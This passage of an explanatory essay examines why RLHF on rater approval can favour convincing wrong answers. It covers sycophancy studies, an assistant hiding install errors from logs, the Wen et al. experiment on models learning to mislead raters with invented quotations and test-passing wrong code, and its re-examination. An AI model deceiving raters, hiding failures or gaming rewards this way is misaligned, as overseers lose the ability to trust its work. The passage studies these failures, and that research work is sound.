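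No experiment can settle how much weight to give novelty compared with importance, but the buyer can choose the weights and write them down, which gives part of the question an answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relied on this kind of preparation to test models on specialist labelling in finance, law and biomedicine. It used only datasets with detailed written guidelines and labels on which experts had reached consensus. Consensus gives a usable gold label when the experts applied the same rule, but it can also hide a compromise between people who wanted different things.

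The manufacturer could likewise tell its lawyers that it needs the money within six months and doesn't mind losing the supplier. The lawyers would then have less to disagree about, though they might still differ over the company's chances in court. A $400-an-hour attorney can find errors in the memo that a cheaper one would miss, but without those instructions, their view on whether to sue would be one lawyer's opinion rather than a gold label.

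## How training on approval favours convincing wrong answers

The false approval rates so far come from raters judging a fixed set of answers. Training on raters' labels changes the model's answers, so the rate can change even if the raters are as careful as before. It tends to rise, because training is quicker to remove the errors that raters catch than the ones they miss.

### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

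Whether the booking program works doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. A hurried rater has some chance of approving it. The reward model predicts the raters' judgment from the program's text, and reinforcement learning directly increases only this prediction, not the chance that the program works or that a rater approves it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large reward model trained on comparisons from the AI company Anthropic matched raters' choices only about 72% of the time. Some of the mismatches probably arose because raters disagreed with one another, which no model could predict.

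Collecting more labels can bring the prediction closer to the raters' approval, but not to correctness.

### A worked example

Engineers don't usually let RLHF chase the reward alone, because the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. A smaller β means a weaker penalty. The best possible result has a simple form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives:

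new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The paper derives the formula by rewriting the quantity being maximised as a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the formula gives the maximum, which real training only approximates.

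Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. The reward is the chance that a hurried rater approves the answer, and the reward model predicts that chance perfectly. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how training works with β = 0.1.

| Answer | Share before | Approval | exp(approval / 0.1) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 40% | 0.6 | 403 | 57% |
| Polished and wrong | 10% | 0.7 | 1,097 | 39% |
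| Plain and wrong | 50% | 0.3 | 20 | 4% |

Training raises accuracy from 40% to 57% and the share of answers that raters approve from 46% to 63%, but it also raises the share of wrong answers that they approve from about 37% to 67%. Raters are as careful as before, still rejecting 70% of the plain wrong answers and 30% of the polished ones, but polished answers now make up 92% of the wrong ones instead of 17%. Their approval is hardly better evidence that an answer is right, since 45% of the answers they approve are wrong, compared with 48% at the start.

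Optimising harder for approval, by lowering β to 0.05, raises approval to 66% but cuts accuracy to 35%, below where it started, because polished wrong answers now make up 65% of the total. An error in the reward model can reduce accuracy by a similar amount. With β back at 0.1, accuracy falls to 34% if the reward model estimates the approval of polished wrong answers at 0.8 instead of 0.7.

If raters were better and approved only half of the polished wrong answers, training would raise accuracy considerably, to 87%. The false approval rate would still rise from 33% to 42%, because training on approval favours the wrong answers that raters approve most often.

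Rewarding correctness instead of approval avoids this. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, nearly every answer would be correct. The few wrong ones would keep their original mix of plain and polished, so raters would still approve 37% of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found in an experiment that false approvals rose much less with training on correctness than with training on approval.

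### Hiding a fault and removing it

Training on approval works much better against insults than against bugs, because offence is a reaction in the reader. Once no reader finds a chatbot's replies offensive, the fault is mostly gone. But if tidy comments and a reassuring explanation stop raters from noticing the bug in the booking program, the program will still let people double-book the room.

Raters' approval is close to the real goal when a model is being trained to avoid offensive text, provided the raters react as other readers would. With code, approval can rise either because a bug has been fixed or because it has become harder to see, and the raters' labels are the same in both cases.

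Coded abuse is an exception. Antisemites sometimes put triple brackets around a name to mark someone as Jewish, and a rater who doesn't know this sees only odd punctuation. Training on that rater's labels could leave the coded insults in place, much as it leaves polished wrong answers. But a rater who knows what the brackets mean can spot the abuse in seconds, while a good programmer may need most of an hour to judge each new program. The company can therefore still fix the problem of coded abuse with labels if it hires raters who know the codes.

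### Assertive wording

The worked example assumes that polish makes raters more likely to approve a wrong answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested one kind of polish, an assertive tone. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers authoritative and others cautious. Crowd workers checked each answer for seven kinds of error and could look facts up. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the two groups found factual errors at very different rates:

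| Tone of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd workers found the fewest. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' percentages are rough because they come from only about 60 answers for each tone.

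The crowd workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Technical language didn't have the same effect. Crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.4% of answers written in technical language and 5.1% of those written in simple language, not a significant difference. The researchers also found fewer errors in the technical answers.

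An earlier experiment in the same paper shows which faults affect a rater's overall score. One group of crowd workers scored 900 answers for quality and another marked the errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a chance-corrected scale) than about factual errors (0.64). Raters notice refusals more easily than factual errors, which take work to find, so a reward model fitted to these scores would mostly learn to avoid the faults that are easy to see.

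It is less clear whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same quality score. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Errors that agree with the user

A wrong answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to record how the two answers in each of 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons differed on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to win. No single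 feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers also tested replies to 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Sun looks yellow from space. One reply agreed with the user. To make it persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A second reply said only that the user was wrong, and a third also explained why.

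The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with a user's misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation highest, but it still scored the agreeing reply highest 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true.

Five crowd workers judged each pair of replies. They also tended to prefer the reply that corrected the user's misconception and explained the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose the reply that agreed with the user, it was probably because they couldn't tell it was false. They had no internet access, and the reply wasn't flattering them, because they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

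Optimising for these scores had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work that the user said they liked. It was already sycophantic before that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

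A newer audit finds only a weak preference for agreement in raters' labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how much answers agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's set, raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

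Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right. But when the user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, raters in Chatbot Arena still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. The preference seems to depend on the raters and their task. The researchers didn't train a model on these labels, so the audit doesn't show how training on them would affect a model.

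A weak preference can grow during training, though. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from AI judges. Some judges used criteria that stressed a value such as supportiveness, and others used criteria that stressed its opposite. The resulting models' rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement, but with 20 random values the effect went in both directions.

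### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which way training will push a behaviour. They start from the same formula as the worked example, in which each answer has a weight of exp(reward / β). If a share p of the starting model's answers show the behaviour, training changes that share by:

p × (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / Z

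W₁ is the average weight of answers that show the behaviour, W₀ is that of the others, and Z is that of all answers. For the polished wrong answers in the example, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (1,097 − 190) / 281 = 0.29, a rise from 10% to 39%. For both kinds of wrong answer together, W₁ is about 200 and W₀ is 403, so their total share falls.

Because the weights are exponential, a few highly rewarded answers can dominate an average. When β is 0.05, the average weight is about 201,000 for all wrong answers (W₁) and about 163,000 for correct ones (W₀), so training makes wrong answers more common. This happens even though raters approve only 37% of the original wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones. A company that checked only these approval rates would expect training to make wrong answers less common.

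Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other questions, this selection made sycophancy less common.

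### Raters who see only part of the situation

Sometimes the rater can't see the evidence of a fault. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log of the results. If the assistant tries to install a package called CUDA and fails, the log shows an error message, unless the assistant adds a short command that discards errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

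Suppose the rater values a failed installation at −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, and values no attempt at 0. A log with no error message could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, that log is worth −3 on average, which is better than the −5 for an honest error message. Training on these ratings rewards the assistant for hiding errors unless the rater is at least five-sixths sure that a missing error message means a hidden failure.

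Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message, so a suspicious rater assumes the assistant skipped it and gives a bad rating. The assistant can avoid this by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on approval has two basic ways to go wrong. Suppose the log depends only on what happened, and the ratings favour some behaviour other than the best one. Compared with the best behaviour, the favoured one must then make the rater overestimate the results more (deceptive inflation), give up some real value so that the rater underestimates them less (overjustification), or do both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices follow a simple formula. Lang and colleagues expect RLHF to do worse with real raters.

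The experiments used simulated raters and two small examples. In all but four runs, the assistant's behaviour changed at the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted. The researchers then gave the training algorithm an exact description of what the rater could see and believed about the rest, though nobody would know a real rater's beliefs so precisely. This produced the best behaviour in three of four tests, and the researchers attribute one of those three to luck. It failed in the fourth, which involved installing CUDA, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so ratings can't show which behaviour the rater would prefer.

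A rater who reads the booking program without running it is in a similar position, seeing the text but not what it does.

### Ratings given after the outcome

If raters misjudge an answer because they can't see its consequences, one remedy is to show them the consequences before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot that had access to the features and prices of three products, which the customer couldn't see. The customer might need an 8K television, ask the chatbot about it and then decide whether to buy. Ordinary RLHF collects the rating at the end of the conversation. RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, first simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding that the television isn't 8K, and then collects the rating.

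The researchers scored the real outcome separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, with more points the closer its price was to the lowest for a suitable product. As they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the outcome score fell below zero. In one conversation, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did, while a chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth.

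The ratings used for training came from a language model playing the customer. To test the trained chatbots, the researchers recruited 200 people, who rated the conversation once before and once after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
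| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. People's first ratings correlated significantly with their outcome scores for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight works because a chatbot can raise a customer's expectations but can't change what the television does. According to their analysis, the chatbot's own model of the world can even supply the simulated outcomes, as long as the conversation doesn't influence the simulation.

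Simulating the outcome was easy here because a table of product features already contained the right answer. For the booking program, someone would first have to think of the request that exposes the bug. The outcome of the memo about suing a supplier might be a court's decision years later, and if the manufacturer followed advice not to sue, nobody would learn what the court would have decided.

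## The experiment on misled raters and its re-examination

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, compared how many of a model's wrong answers people accepted before and after it was trained on human approval. None of the experiments described so far made this comparison. Raters accepted far more wrong answers after the training. A later re-examination found serious faults in part of the training code, so some of the results are much better supported than others.

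### Two tasks with a time limit

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words. For each question, Wen and colleagues gave the model the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model picked one and argued for it. Raters saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage in that time would require a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute, so raters had to skim or search for the relevant part. The gold labels came from three to five people with no time limit.

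The programming task used problems from the APPS benchmark. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests and run the program on them. The gold label was "correct" only if the program passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

The 35 raters for the reading task came from the freelance marketplace Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The ten raters for the programming task were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who did badly on ten practice items. Some of those dropped had agreed with all of the model's arguments, and others had handed in explanations that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining raters were probably more careful than an unscreened group.

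A reading judgment earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong, which comes to $30 to $60 an hour for a rater who used the full three minutes. For programs, the bonus also depended on how confident the rater claimed to be:

| Stated confidence | Bonus if right | Bonus if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A student with no idea whether a program worked could guess, claim to be certain and earn $5 on average, compared with $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose these bonuses to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. The bonuses could also have raised the number of approvals, because "unsure" counted as a rejection. But the same bonuses applied before and after the model's training, so they don't explain a change between the two.

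For each dataset, raters judged answers to 250 questions. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and no rater saw the same question twice. Both versions of the model were right on 100 of the questions and both were wrong on another 100. The false approval rate uses only the questions that both versions got wrong, so neither version had an easier set.

### What the training rewarded

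The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate example answers and then used reinforcement learning. They trained the reading model separately, once with each of two reward models. One reward model was specific to the task and was trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study of AI debate. The other was trained on 38,716 general comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

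There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule to imitate a rater. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often.

The rule imitated raters quite well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Raters' verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

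### More approval without more correct answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | Barely any | −1.8 points | Barely any |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
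| False approval rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

A rater guessing at random between the two possible answers would be wrong half the time. Raters on the reading task did only slightly better than that before the model was trained, and did worse than that after it was trained with the task-specific reward.

Each false approval rate rests on about 100 questions. If each wrong program received one judgment before training and one after, the measured rise in programming was 18 points, but the true rise could plausibly be from 5 to 32. Still, nine of the ten programming raters made more errors after training, as did 71% of the reading raters with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one.

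Wen and colleagues also checked whether raters had stopped trying. Raters on the reading task used the full three minutes both times. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

### How wrong answers got past the raters

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried, even though it passed just 26.8% of the official tests and the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

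In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets at 25 roubles each. Each person has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100 roubles, the clerk starts with no change, and the program has to work out whether the clerk can serve everyone in order. The starting model's program looked at the notes of the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and a rater easily spotted this. The trained model's program avoided that mistake but was still wrong. The rater wrote five tests and approved the program after it passed them all.

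The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They used fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and had more branches and loops. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, and the training had rewarded passing simple tests.

In the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots, but both versions chose "alien race" and supplied quotations. A rater pointed out that the starting model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but accepted the trained model's evidence. The starting model also sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for its choice.

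### Training on correctness as a control

To find out whether the imperfect reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Raters judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false approvals rose much less than before.

Less encouragingly, part of the improvement in reading came from raters often choosing "unsure", which counted as a rejection. They did so because the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, since the reward ignored them. With programs, raters' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

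Training a model for correctness can make its answers harder to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) rewarded a model only for solving school mathematics problems correctly, and gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in the model's solutions before this training, but they became slower and less accurate afterwards because the model had developed a peculiar style.

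Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs using a probe instead of a rater. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger, but on the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing.

### The missing story

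Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first meant to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original paper. But each of their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The original starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

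The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. According to a check Chandna and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

A model that answered the remaining 12% or so perfectly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5). It might do slightly better by using clues in the wording of the answers, but accuracy had very little room to rise. The design of the reading task therefore almost guaranteed the finding that training increased approval without increasing correctness.

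The reward models had even less information, since their input contained the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story. In the Belphin example, such a reward model can't check whether the Belphins are robots or whether a quotation is real. It can only score how plausible the argument sounds, so training rewarded the model for making invented evidence more plausible.

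Chandna and colleagues write that the paper doesn't mention these features of the design. This is slightly overstated, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the main text doesn't discuss the omission and calls the training "a standard RLHF pipeline". The paper also cites the rise in correctness in the control as a sign that the training code worked. But the few answerable questions could have produced a modest rise, so it doesn't rule out the problem.

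### The rerun with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. They had to use a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't take in more than 4,096 tokens. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. Reward and accuracy now rose together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

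Because several things had changed at once, they ran another version that kept the newer model and the new instructions but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that wasn't given the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the full story caused most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had already disappeared.

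That second result weakens one of their conclusions. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, yet it disappeared while the text was still missing. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop the fall in accuracy. They also point out that the original result looks fragile, since fairly small changes removed it.

Their definition of reward hacking also leaves out what the raters measured. A model whose accuracy stays flat can still become better at defending its wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't recruit any raters, so they don't know whether people would have accepted more wrong answers in either rerun. They reran only one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward, because each run needed eight high-end chips for about three days and their academic budget couldn't cover more runs.

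### The original researchers' reply

Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story from the reward model as a deliberate imitation of flawed human supervision. They argue that raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long document, and that judges in the earlier debate study couldn't read the whole story either. They also say that popular training software commonly shortens text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. Wen and colleagues never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

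The comparison with hurried raters has some merit. The experiment's own raters had three minutes with the story and still misjudged more than 40% of the starting model's answers, so access to the text barely helped them. Training a reward model on their verdicts would have given it little information about which answers were correct.

But hurried raters can still look up a suspicious quotation, which a reward model can't do without the story. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the debate study had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared in the story. The reward model in the misleading-model experiment had neither.

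The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. Raters' lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question. Some companies may well cut documents this severely to save money, but a model trained that way has little chance to learn that correct answers are rewarded. The result therefore applies mainly to companies that make the same mistake.

The two groups also disagree about whether the misleading behaviour was "unintended", the word on which the paper bases its claim to novelty. Wen and colleagues didn't intend it, and the reward wasn't explicitly designed to encourage it. But when a model can't find the right answer and the reward model used to train it can't recognise that answer, the model can do little to raise its reward except sound right. Ordinary training doesn't have to involve these conditions.

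### What still holds

The raters' high error rates before training don't depend on the faulty reward. Raters who had the full passage and a bonus for accuracy accepted 41% to 47% of the starting model's wrong answers about it. Raters accepted 30% of its wrong programs, even though the researchers had dropped half of the people they hired. Chandna and colleagues found that about 35% of the starting model's programs were correct. A rater who rejected every program unread would therefore have had an error rate of about 35%, only slightly worse than the 31% for people who spent nine minutes on each.

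The rates for reading may not carry over exactly to other models, because the starting model also had to answer without most of the story and often made up its evidence. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found something similar with a different kind of task. When people received no feedback on their answers, an AI assistant persuaded them in 81% of conversations where it argued for a true answer and 48% where it argued for a false one.

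The programming result is also plausible, because the missing stories don't affect it and the reward came from running real tests. The model's behavior matches that reward. It was rewarded for passing two simple tests, and its wrong programs then passed the simple tests that raters wrote, including tests it had not seen in training.

Shortened text may still have contributed. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit could have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why raters found them hard to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

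A bigger reservation is that the programming experiment didn't train a reward model on anyone's labels. It shows that optimising for a check as shallow as a typical rater's can produce faulty programs that real raters accept. A reward model trained on thousands of verdicts from different people might be harder to exploit, or might have its own weaknesses.

On the reading task, people did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers. This shows that a model can learn to fool people who have the story by training against a reward model that doesn't have it. But the 24-point rise in false approvals can't be used to estimate what happens when the model and the reward model can both read the text.

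The rerun also doesn't show that the effect would be zero. In the previous section's worked example, training raised both accuracy and the false approval rate. The rerun's model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers are.

### Related experiments

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with new human raters. The closest is the shopping-chatbot experiment by Liang and colleagues, which avoids one of the original experiment's main faults because the chatbot had the facts it needed to answer honestly. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and worsened real outcomes when the chatbot recommended restaurants or advised students on courses. But simulated customers supplied the training ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be with real raters' labels.

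*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off in style. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction. On a shopping benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

Training a chatbot explicitly to persuade can reduce its accuracy by a fairly small amount. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), training chatbots with a reward model for persuasiveness made them 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. These figures come from political conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to change people's minds, so they don't estimate the side effects of training a chatbot to be helpful.

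A model that can fool an AI judge can't necessarily fool people. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model trained to argue for an assigned answer convinced its AI judge 52% of the time, up from 36% before that training. Some of its strategies, such as repeating itself, didn't work on other AI models. This is a reason to value the original experiment's use of human raters, despite the problems with its training.

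A model rewarded for one wrong answer might also learn to mislead people about other things. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When an AI judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the model they had trained 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

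The form of an answer spread to new questions much more easily. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. If the same is true of arguments, a model rewarded for one invented quotation might not repeat it, but could learn to support its answers with confident quotations. Yue and Vance used short factual answers and no human raters, so this is only a possible explanation for the reading results.

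A better test would give the model and the reward model the full text, train the reward model on verdicts from ordinary raters, and have new raters judge the answers that are still wrong after training. Paying the raters would be cheap. The original study took 150 hours of raters' time, which would cost about $9,000 at $60 an hour, roughly the most its raters could earn.

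## What more raters, better raters and more time can fix

A company that doesn't trust its labels can put more raters on each item, hire better raters or give them more time. All three cost money, and each removes only some kinds of mistakes. If an error is persuasive enough, adding raters can make the label worse.

### More raters

Suppose five raters judge an item independently and the majority decides. If each rater is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

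10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five raters are right. There are ten ways to pick three raters out of five, and five ways to pick four. When p is 90%, the terms are 7.3%, 32.8% and 59.0%, so the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

If p is instead the chance that one rater approves a wrong answer, the same formula gives the chance that a majority does. In the experiment on misled raters, p reached 65% for one reading task. At that rate, a majority of five would approve 76% of wrong answers.

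| One rater's false approval rate | Majority of five | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Almost 0% |
| 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 76% | 94% |

Majority voting exaggerates whatever most raters tend to do, so it helps when each rater is wrong less than 50% of the time and does harm when each is wrong more often. If the company instead accepts an answer only when all five raters approve, it accepts 12% of the wrong answers in the bottom row. But if each rater approves 90% of correct answers, it also rejects 41% of those.

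All these figures depend on raters making their mistakes independently, so that one rater's miss doesn't change the chance that the next will miss too. Misclicks and lapses of attention are roughly independent, but misjudgments often aren't, because raters take the same shortcuts. Anyone checking the booking program in a hurry will probably try one booking that is clearly free and one that starts in the middle of another. If five raters all do this, they run the same two tests five times, and the fifth approval adds almost no evidence that the program works.

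Suppose 5% of items contain a trap that fools every rater, and each rater also makes independent mistakes on about 5% of the rest. Each rater is right about 90% of the time, but a majority vote of five is right only 95% of the time, and a vote of a thousand would do no better.

The 76% figure also changes if some errors are more persuasive than others. If half of the wrong answers fool everyone and the other half fool 30% of raters, wrong answers still fool 65% of raters on average, but a majority vote of five raters approves 58% of them. Adding raters would bring this down to 50% and no further, because a majority still approves the errors that most raters miss.

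A fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind gives an idea of how much raters' mistakes overlap. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 crowd workers judge whether 1,918 sentences by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The workers could search the web and took about 2.4 minutes per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and combining an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%.

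Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 90%. Most of the shortfall probably comes from sentences that many raters misjudged, although mistakes in the gold labels could explain some of it. Paying for more than five times as many ratings removed only about a fifth of the errors.

### Better raters

Expertise matters most when it raises a rater's chance of catching an error from below 50% to above it. A single specialist who misses 35% of persuasive errors does better than a majority vote of any number of lay raters who each miss 65%, and hiring more such specialists helps further. On questions without an agreed answer, paying more for a rater may only add another opinion, as the disagreements between experts showed.

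Specialists are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to stretch their time. One is to let an AI model label everything and ask people only about the doubtful cases. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) do this for pairs of answers:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these picks, then see how far it scores each chosen answer above the rejected one. A wide gap suggests that the label fits the general pattern.
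3. If the reward model strongly prefers the rejected answer, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the most doubtful of the remaining pairs.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels they have least reason to doubt. Then they look for doubtful pairs again.

In one test on Anthropic's set of 161,000 comparisons, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels alone matched the gold labels 74.7% of the time. When humans labeled a selected 6% of the pairs, the figure rose to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only about a sixteenth as much. At a dollar a label, labeling the selected pairs instead of the whole set would save about $150,000.

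However, no one labelled anything new for this experiment. The "human" labels came from the existing dataset, which was known to contain many mistakes, so the researchers had trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed the 25% that conflicted with its predictions. This produced a better chatbot, according to an AI judge. But the gold labels then followed a pattern that one reward model had already learned, which probably made it easier for another to learn from few examples. With fresh labels from real raters, 6% might not be enough.

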